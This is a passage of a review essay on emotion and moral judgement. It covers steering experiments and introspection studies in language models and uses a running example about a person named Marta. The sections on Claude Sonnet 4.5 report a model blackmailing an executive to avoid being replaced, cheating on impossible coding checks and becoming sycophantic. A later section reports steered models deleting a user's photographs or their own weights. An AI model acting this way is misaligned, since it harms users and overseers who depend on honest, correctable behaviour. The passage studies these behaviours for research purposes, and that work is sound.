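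*Neuroscientists link low self-awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the study, describes this as a result about self-awareness. That term is too broad for what was measured, which was how well participants knew when they had misjudged some dots. Nobody asked them why they preferred one group of protesters, so the study doesn't show that people with strong convictions are worse at explaining their judgements. Only 38 people had usable data on both measures, and the researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance. With so few people, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, and even then it wouldn't show which thing caused the other.

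The review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* discusses the result alongside earlier work in which people with poor metacognition were more dogmatic about politics. It suggests that metacognition has a fundamental role in making beliefs rigid, but these correlations are not enough to support that claim.

*The Role of Moral Conviction in Neural, Attentional, and Metacognitive Processes* (Cao, 2026), a dissertation, tested people's confidence about facts related to their opinions. The questions covered moral issues, such as capital punishment, and other matters, such as whether it is better to binge-watch a series or spread it out. Stronger moral conviction made people more confident but no more accurate. Their confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly moralised view.

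If Marta feels strongly about people taking credit for others' work, she may be surer than she should be that Tom did it on purpose. This doesn't settle whether she would be any worse at telling why she thinks so.

### What people admit and what they deny

People seem most willing to admit an influence they would defend, such as respect for minorities or concern for teenagers. They also admit influences that don't reflect badly on them, which may be why so many students blamed the power saw. They tend to deny influences that would make them look foolish or unfair. The shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had swayed them may be an example.

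If Marta fits this pattern, she would readily say she was angry on the analyst's behalf, because many people think a decent person would be. She would be slower to say she was hard on Tom because of her deposit. This difference could arise even if both angers had affected her equally and she had noticed neither effect.

A tactful colleague could make the second admission easier by telling her that everyone is a bit sharp after a row with a landlord. Cruz and Mata's results suggest that this would make her more likely to agree, whether or not the row had made any difference.

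## Emotion-like states and moral judgement in language models

To find out whether Marta's verdict on Tom depends on her anger, an experimenter would have to remove the anger without changing what she knows about him. Nobody can do that cleanly to a person. Researchers can get closer with a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, because they can read and change the numbers it computes while it runs.

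### Activations, emotion vectors and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are the model's activations, and those from the last layer determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next token.

Researchers find an emotion vector by comparing a model's average activations on different sets of stories. Suppose each activation were a list of only three numbers. When the model processes stories about desperate characters, the numbers average 5, 2 and 7. Across stories about all kinds of emotion, they average 3, 2 and 4. The "desperate" vector is the difference between the two lists, which is 2, 0 and 3. The vector is active on a new text if the activations there shift in that direction.

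Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs. If the current activations are 1, 6 and 2, adding half of the "desperate" vector makes them 2, 6 and 3.5. The input text stays the same, so a change in the model's answers comes from the added numbers. But adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model, so it helps to try random vectors of the same size for comparison.

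None of this shows that a model feels anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" to mean emotion-like behaviour produced by a model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that the term doesn't imply any experience.

### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic listed 171 emotion words and had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. In one topic, a person finds their article published under someone else's name. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.

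The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors became active in the situations one would expect. A message from a user whose coworker had been taking credit for their work activated the "angry" vector. When a user said they had taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, even though nothing else in the message changed.

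Other researchers have found similar vectors in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that in two small models with public weights, the main difference between emotion vectors correlated with how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour even in a model about a thousandth the size of some current ones.

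In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same vectors track the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant that the model plays, so an active vector doesn't show whose emotion it represents. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though they may have missed it.

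One of their transcripts looks a lot like moral anger. A user asked how to keep young people on low incomes engaged with a game that had chance-based mechanics. The "angry" vector was active while the model considered the harms this could do, and the model then refused. Like the brain scans of people reading trolley dilemmas, this doesn't show whether the activity helped produce the verdict.

### What the model prefers

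To find out whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues gave it 64 activities in pairs and asked which it would prefer. They converted its answers into Elo scores, which rise when an option is chosen over others. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The more active the "blissful" vector was when the model read about an activity, the more it tended to prefer that activity (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time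 after the first change and 15 per cent after the second.

Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also tended to change them most (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's preferences. But preferring one activity to another isn't a moral judgement, since a person can dislike an activity without thinking it wrong.

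### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The best-known results concern misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model sometimes threatens to expose the affair.

In another test, the model has to write code that passes a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them all. One task is to add up a list of 100,000 numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the checks' lists happen to be evenly spaced, so a model can pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

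The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one version of each test. The added vector was only 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate was about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. These are the two extremes, so the increase over the unsteered model is smaller. The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, but it too often recognised the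 scenario as a test.

Unpleasant emotions had different effects. Adding "sad" made blackmail less common, as did adding "happy". Adding a small amount of "angry" made it more common, but with a large amount the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with.

Steering the model towards the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it shouldn't. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence, but when steered towards "loving" it called the paintings a gift. Steering away from the same three vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

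### Whether the emotion showed in the text

In the blackmail test, a reader could often spot the "desperate" vector's influence in the model's written reasoning. Adding the vector made the reasoning frantic, and in one transcript the model concluded that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters.

By contrast, when Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector during the list task, they found no clearly visible sign of desperation or any other emotion in the model's cheating. In the transcript they print, the model tries the honest solution, sees it fail, notices that the numbers are evenly spaced and writes code that uses the formula. When they steered away from "calm" instead, the model cheated just as often on this task but wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

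Steering can change what a model does without obvious signs of emotion in what it writes. It isn't clear how common this is, because the researchers describe an example but don't count how many steered transcripts looked calm. They say that visible signs of emotion generally increased with stronger steering.

In a blackmail experiment, the model blackmailed Kyle more often when steered away from "nervous", and it expressed few moral reservations. The unsteered model usually raised ethical concerns even when it went ahead. In one transcript, the steered model called blackmail "ethically justified", partly on the grounds that protecting marriages from infidelity has moral value. This looks like a moral verdict that depended on the steering, and its stated reasons don't mention nervousness or its absence. But this is only one transcript, and the unsteered model might occasionally write the same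 thing.

### Desperation or a desperate situation

The "desperate" vector is named after the stories researchers used to find it, but stories about desperate people are also about people running out of options. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may mainly represent the situation. On that view, the "desperate" vector becomes more active after several failed attempts because the model represents its options as narrowing, and less active once the model finds a way forward, honest or not.

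Peiris also cites the safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that adding vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for unpleasant ones made them less common. A vector for "paranoia", an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for "perfectionist", a personality trait. Perhaps both made the model treat the situation as calling for care.

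Part of her case is weaker. She argues that the model would have sounded desperate if desperation had caused the cheating, but people can act on strong feelings while sounding composed, and Hume thought they often did. She also finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector became active while the model presented an incorrect proof, but people can be pleased with a bad proof too.

Still, the distinction matters, because testing whether a judgement depends on a feeling means changing the feeling but not the known facts. Steering keeps the text the same, but if the added vector also encodes something like "there is no other way out", it may change what the model represents as true. That would be more like lying to Marta about Tom than like making her angry.

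Peiris proposes checking whether other internal signs of cheating appear before or after the "desperate" vector becomes active. If they appear before it or at the same time, desperation may be a by-product. Neither study she discusses reports this comparison.

### Adding emotion words to moral scenarios

A much simpler method is to put an emotion into the scenario. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations that people had posted on an internet forum to ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept those on which opinion was divided and made two new versions of each. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" in one version, with "sadness" replacing "relief" in the other. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a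 clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

They also used claims in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The last column shows how often adding the same emotion to all four claims made the unreasonable ones score higher than the reasonable ones.

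| Model | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Order reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

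The more capable models were generally less affected. Saim and Jiang describe a pattern in which positive emotions make acts seem more acceptable and negative ones less, but only four of the seven models show both effects. Individual changes also varied widely. With negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings fell by about half a point on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 2.29, so many must have been much larger, and some ratings rose.

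These results provide little evidence about whether a model's own state affects its judgements, because the emotion belongs to the narrator. How someone feels about what they did can be evidence about why they did it or what sort of person they are. If Tom had said, "Feeling proud, I put my name on her report," a calm reader might think worse of him than if he had said he felt remorse. One template began with "Out of", as in "Out of compassion", which states a motive.

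Remorse led the models to rate acts as more acceptable, although it is unpleasant, and relief led them to rate acts as less acceptable, although it is pleasant. These two results make sense if the models treated remorse as a sign that the narrator knew better, and relief as a sign that he had expected to get into trouble. They are harder to explain if unpleasant words simply lower the ratings.

Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Their average was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four followed the pattern that Saim and Jiang describe. Saim and Jiang conclude that models respond to emotion words in a way that people don't, but four people is a very small sample. Each person also rated all three versions of a situation, while the models rated each version separately. Someone who notices that only one word has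 changed may try to be consistent.

### Steering moral judgements

A better test would keep the scenario unchanged and steer the model while it judges. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models this way while the models made choices, including some about money. They compared telling a model to act as if it felt an emotion with adding the emotion's vector to its activations. Norbert Schwarz, who developed the feelings-as-information theory with Clore, is a co-author.

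When Tak and colleagues told a model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. It could reason in quite a detached way, for example that the user wanted it to show fear and so it should avoid the gamble. Adding a fear vector also made the model more cautious, but it still paid attention to the odds, and its reasoning sounded frightened. The vector's effects were smaller and less reliable than those of the instruction. The researchers call the response to the instruction "thinking about emotion" and the response to the vector "emotional thinking".

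Researchers could use the same method on moral judgement by adding a disgust vector while a model rates how wrong an act is. Harsher ratings would suggest that disgust amplifies the model's judgements, but the vector may also represent the idea that something is wrong, since people often describe wrongdoing as disgusting. Psychologists avoided using anger in their experiments for the same reason.

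Several kinds of vector can change a model's moral answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) derives vectors by adding emotional details, or details about consequences or relationships, to moral scenarios. On the plain scenarios, each unit of steering shifted the model's preferences by 0.028 with the emotional vector, 0.025 with the consequences vector and 0.020 with the relationships vector. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) shifted moral answers with vectors for moral concepts such as fairness and loyalty. So the fact that an emotion vector changes a model's moral judgements doesn't mean that emotion has a special role in them.

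### Choosing between two zones

The desperate cheating suggests that a state can influence a model without showing in its words, but the experimenters were steering the model while it acted. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an earlier state still affects a model after the steering stops. For each of seven models, they made a vector for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) by taking the average activations for passages about contentment, relief and similar states and subtracting the average for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread.

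The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during its visits to one of the zones. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

The model favoured the zone partly because it could still read its own nicer descriptions of the zone. When the researchers ran the same text through the model again without steering, it still tended to favour the zone with the nicer descriptions.

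To remove this influence, they had the model write all its descriptions without steering, then ran the finished text through it again and steered only during the passages about one zone. As a model reads, it stores some of its computations in a key-value cache for later use. Only this cache differed, since the text was the same and the steering was off when the model chose. Five of the seven models still favoured the zone more when the steering had been more positive. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, although Qwen3-32B did show an effect when asked which zone to avoid.

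Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects, as did vectors for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors or fast and slow. This makes it unlikely that just any meaningful vector would have had the same effect.

In some ways this resembles Marta's old resentment about the promotion. The original upset is over and nothing on the page mentions it, but it still affects the choice. However, these choices are between two meaningless labels, with no facts to weigh and nobody who could be wronged. The hidden influence that makes a model lean towards Zone K7 might have no effect on how it judges a story about bribery, just as people's feelings sway their ratings of abstract paintings much more than their moral judgements.

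The effect also didn't depend on who visited the zones. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that the visitor was someone called Maya. In the three models they tested, steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. Steering during Maya's visits even changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have stored the pleasantness as a fact about the zone, much as Marta might take her leftover anger as a fact about Tom, although Marta had been angry herself and these passages described someone else's visits.

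Part of the effect seems to come from training. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The hidden influence was small in the version that had only learned to predict text. It grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. The valence vector hardly changed, so this training apparently linked an existing representation to the model's choices.

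In a last experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use one tool to apply an unexplained "adjustment" (the valence vector) to itself and another to clear it. When the researchers imposed strong negative steering, the model cleared it on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for random vectors and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering. It didn't apply positive steering to itself more often than when the researchers imposed no steering.

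In one transcript, the model cleared the negative steering in the same turn in which it wrote, "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences." The two are consistent, because a system with no experiences could still remove a state that interferes with its work. The steering was also on while the model decided, and its vector was built partly from passages about frustration, so it may simply have made the model more likely to reset things. Developers can also train a model to deny having experiences regardless of what is going on inside it. Clearing the steering isn't a report of the model's internal state either, and researchers have to test separately whether a model can report such states.

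## Whether language models report the states that steer them

If someone asks a language model how it feels or why it made a choice, it will usually give a fluent answer. This answer is weak evidence about the model's internal state, because the model could have produced the same words without drawing on that state.

Models learn from human text, which is full of people describing their feelings and explaining their decisions. A model can therefore explain itself as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, by drawing on general knowledge of what usually motivates people. Training models to talk about themselves can also give them stock answers, such as a denial that they have experiences. And if steering has made a model write a page of gloomy prose, the model can infer from the page that something is wrong.

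Researchers have controls for each of these, and for two less obvious problems.

| Where the words may come from | Control |
|---|---|
| Human text | Change the internal state but not the text, and see whether the report changes |
| Training in how to talk about itself | Ask the same question on "sham" trials, with nothing added |
| The model's own earlier output | Show it the same output with the steering switched off |
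| General disruption of the model | Add random vectors instead |
| A push towards answering "yes" | Add the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions |

A sham trial, in which nothing is done to the model, reveals a stock answer because the model gives the same answer as when something has been done to it. The trial can't show whether the model is able to report its states but gives the stock answer instead. To test that, researchers have to undo the training that produced the stock answer.

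Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been.
- It doesn't rely on the model reading its own output.
- The model registers something about the state before putting it into words.

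A model that calls itself a language model only because developers trained it to meets the first condition but not the second. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise require the state to help cause the report. The last condition is the hardest to test. If a researcher adds a "love" vector and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" just because the vector makes that word likely. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

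### Injected pain

In 2026 Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg reported finding a "pain" vector in several open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. When the researchers added the vector to fine-tuned models, the models pressed a button described as deleting a user's photographs, or their own weights, in 50 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the button, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without the vector.

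In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B can report when this vector is active. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training). Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters, that removes their tendency to deny having feelings.

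Each trial had three steps:

1. The model read a neutral task and answered it while Ferrara added a pain, sadness, fear or random vector, or nothing.
2. In a new turn, with the vector still applied to the earlier text, the model said whether anything had changed. It chose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.
3. The model answered the same question about the same text with no vector anywhere.

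The third step is the text-only control. At the highest dose, the pain vector made Qwen2.5-32B write phrases like "help pinpoint where I am stupid", which might be enough to suggest that something was wrong. A model's report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the report the model gives from the text alone.

Ferrara used three wordings of the question and four doses, with 120 trials for each combination. With the pain vector, this gave 36 combinations across the two smaller models and the 7B adapter. In 35 of them, the models never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 trials, and in 3 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials, half of them with its adapter. Without the adapter, it reported no change all 17,640 times.

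The model's activations still contained information about the state just before the report. Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier, on those activations, and it distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when only the altered text was available. Ferrara also trained a small adapter to report the state, using transcripts whose text was identical in every condition. The adapter's reports were always correct on new tasks with the same wording.

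Ferrara trained adapters on six vectors and tested them on five new ones. Under the training wording, Qwen correctly named the new vectors at most 6 per cent of the time, and Llama never did. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. The adapters seem to have learned labels for particular vectors and little about reporting states in general, so their training doesn't show that the models had an unused ability to report their states.

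Trained denial doesn't fully explain the failure to report these states either. With the adapter that removes the denial, Qwen2.5-7B gave another stock answer to one wording, reporting "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 per cent of trials in every condition, including the sham trials.

The models may have been right not to choose "pain". When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending "I feel:", the pain vector produced words like "guilty" and "ashamed", and none of the 160 completions across all the vectors contained a word for physical pain. But "nothing" was wrong, and the models without adapters nearly always gave that answer.

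### Steered choices and steered answers

The pain vector changed the models' choices. Qwen2.5-32B had to press either a button that deleted a user's photographs or one that turned on a desk lamp. Without steering, it never deleted the photographs, but it deleted them in 80 per cent of trials with the pain vector and 29 per cent with the sadness vector. When the other button did nothing, each vector led it to delete them in about 56 per cent of trials, so the effect isn't always specific to pain.

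In another version, the harmful button was supposed to relieve the model's pain. With the pain vector on, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's files in 67 per cent of trials when that button was described first, but in only 9 per cent when it was described second. Much of the effect was therefore a shift towards the first option. Ferrara asked for a report after each choice, and Qwen2.5-32B never named pain, even in the reports that followed its 373 harmful choices. Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 5.8 per cent of reports after a harmful choice with the vector on, compared with 15.2 per cent from the text alone.

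Marta is still angry when her co-worker asks about Tom, so it may be fairer to keep the vector on while the model answers, which Ferrara also tried. At roughly the dose in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At the highest dose, Llama named it in 38 per cent of reports about itself, but also in 38 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage that Ferrara presented as someone else's. The vector was affecting everything the model wrote, so the model's use of the word was weak evidence that it had noticed its own state.

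An unsteered copy of each model did better as an observer. When it read the highest-dose answers as somebody else's writing, it recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the model. When the question was about the model's own state, the same kind of text led it to name pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. This looks like the bias blind spot, though judging the tone of a passage is also easier than reporting one's own state.

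Some other states did affect the reports. In 6 of 20 comparisons with the vector kept on, models named sadness or fear more often when describing themselves than when describing the neutral passage. For Qwen2.5-7B at the highest dose of fear, the rates were 37 per cent for itself and 7.5 per cent for the passage. In two comparisons, models named sadness more often when describing the passage.

Ferrara also looked for traces too weak to change the answer. In the smaller models, the study tested additional vectors for joy, anger, calm, the ocean, bread and music, and measured the probability of each of eleven possible answers. If the vectors had no specific effect, the correct answer should gain the most probability in about one task in eleven, or 9 per cent. In Qwen at the highest dose, it gained the most in 15 to 55 per cent of tasks for joy, calm, the ocean and music. For anger, the figure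 reached 17 per cent at a lower dose. Pain and sadness never showed a clear effect, and neither did any vector in Llama. Even in Qwen, the correct answer seldom became the most likely one, so a user would have seen little difference.

Other ways of asking produced a few larger effects. At the highest dose of fear, Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter completed "Right now I feel" with something fearful in 24 per cent of trials, and it never did so when given the text alone. But of Ferrara's 441 comparisons in this part of the work, 22 showed more correct reports than the text-only control, and chance alone might produce about 11.

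### Asking for a number

A choice between "pain" and "nothing" could miss changes that a finer scale would detect. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open-weight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their own states from 0 to 9, such as how happy they were "right now", at each turn of 100 conversations. The researchers kept the questions and ratings out of later turns. Probes measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

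Martorell and Bianchi read each probe twice, first over the model's last response before the question and then as the model began its answer. They tested eight models on four states, giving 32 model-state pairs. The ratings had a significant positive relationship with the earlier reading in 13 pairs and with the later one in 19. Within those pairs, the earlier reading explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings and the later one 13.6 per cent, which correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37. These figures overstate how closely the ratings followed the readings overall, because they leave out the pairs with no clear positive relationship.

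Asking the model about its feelings also changed the state the probe measured. The probe's reading after the question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its reading at the same point after the user's next ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply had just as large an effect, so the change isn't specific to questions about feelings.

Steering along a probe's direction moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs, so the ratings did respond to the states. But they often responded to the wrong state as well. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 pairs, when chance would give about 8, and larger models did no better. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be picking up the number the model is about to give.

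Martorell and Bianchi mention one comparison in much more advanced models, from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It found at most moderate correlations between the models' ratings of their own sentiment and readings from emotion probes. Those readings, too, were taken only after the question.

### Noticing an injected concept

Results are more encouraging when experiments warn the model what to look for. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into them, then asked whether they detected one. In the main test, the injected vectors represented 50 random words, such as "dust" and "poetry". To succeed, a model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word, then identify the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials.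 Adding the same vectors during unrelated questions didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

In some failed trials, the injected concept still appeared in the model's answer. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In other trials, the model noticed the concept and claimed an emotional response to it. Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated, because the experiment can confirm only that the model noticed and identified the injected concept.

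The warning helped a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without the warning, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Lindsey also ran something close to a choice-blindness experiment. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have checked its earlier activations, whereas the people in the park apparently trusted the marks on their form. But a researcher can make the model claim an intention it never had by altering those activations.

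*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how such detection works, mainly in Gemma3-27B. By default, certain patterns of activity make the model answer "no". An injected concept activates many other patterns, which together suppress the "no". Each of these is weak evidence of a disturbance. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processing in later layers, so a model can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

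The ability to detect injections comes from training. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 42 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, real detection first appeared with direct preference optimisation. Berg and Kaiser found that hidden states gained influence over an earlier OLMo model's choices at the same stage. Perhaps this training makes hidden states both more influential and easier to report, though the two teams tested different states.

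Training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64 per cent of fairly weak injections, up from 11 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in writing while its activations showed signs of detecting them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. Ferrara's 32B results may therefore understate what Qwen can report, because the prompts offered no such encouragement.

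In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) prevented models from using their own output as a clue. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, asked the model which place it was, and scored only the first token of the answer. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | What it had to do | Success | False alarms |
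|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Notice and name a concept | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | Notice a concept | 39% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Locate a concept | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | Locate a concept | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Locate a concept | 44% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Name injected pain | 0.3% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Name injected pain | 0% | 0% |

The two Llama results are less contradictory than they look. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and kept the 300 concepts that model had located most accurately. Their task also didn't require the model to identify the concept. But random vectors left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to any disturbance.

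### Reporting how much something counted

A model that notices a state may still not know how much that state affected its answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of knowledge with a method like the one used to study people choosing homes. Adam Morris, who led the research on home choices, also worked on this study.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, including ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and they never showed the models these weights. After training, the models made new choices for each character and, in separate sessions, reported how heavily they were weighing each feature.

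The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices, and the correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.50. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result. The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate sessions, so they couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices.

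Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights weren't among the examples. It also raised the correlations for reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations pool the features of all the characters, so they aren't directly comparable with those for people choosing homes.

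However, the models may not have been observing their decisions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the training could have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. Similarly, Marta might know that she is harsh after quarrels without noticing whether today's quarrel affected her.

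*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is a first attempt to settle such questions by looking inside the model. In models whose reports matched their choices, the preferences appeared in the same parts of the network that seemed to produce the reports, which suggests that the choices and reports had a common cause. But the preferences were simple, all the models came from one family, and the method can distinguish groups of models but can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded.

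Two other teams compared models with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended for people. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues found that a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Binder's team acknowledged that their favourable result is limited, because a model could work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. Marta could likewise predict that she will call Tom dishonest without knowing why.

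### From noticing a state to explaining a judgement

Ferrara's results, and nearly all of Martorell and Bianchi's evidence, come from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Ferrara notes that larger models have not yet been measured. Lindsey tested more capable models, but finished before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose "desperate" vector made it cheat. The evidence that a Claude model can notice an injected concept therefore comes from different models than the evidence that emotion vectors change a Claude model's behaviour.

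None of these experiments asked a model why it had made a moral judgement. A researcher could add an "angry" vector while a model decides what should happen to Tom, then ask the model why it was so hard on him. It would probably cite what he did to the analyst, as Marta would. To show that the model had detected the anger's influence, the researcher would have to find that it cited anger more often with the vector than on sham trials or when it had only its own words to go on. The researcher would also have to check that the vector had changed the verdict.

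An emotion that fits the situation may be especially hard to detect. Macar and colleagues describe detection as requiring a model to recognise whether its internal state fits the context. The concept "bread" is out of place in a conversation about injected thoughts, but anger fits a story about stolen credit, which can activate an "angry" vector without any steering. If a researcher added more anger, even a model that was good at noticing stray concepts might treat all of it as a response to the story.

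## What a hidden emotional source means for trust in stated values

Marta and a language model can each state a value without being able to report that something like anger helped produce it. How much this matters depends on what other people want to rely on the statement for.

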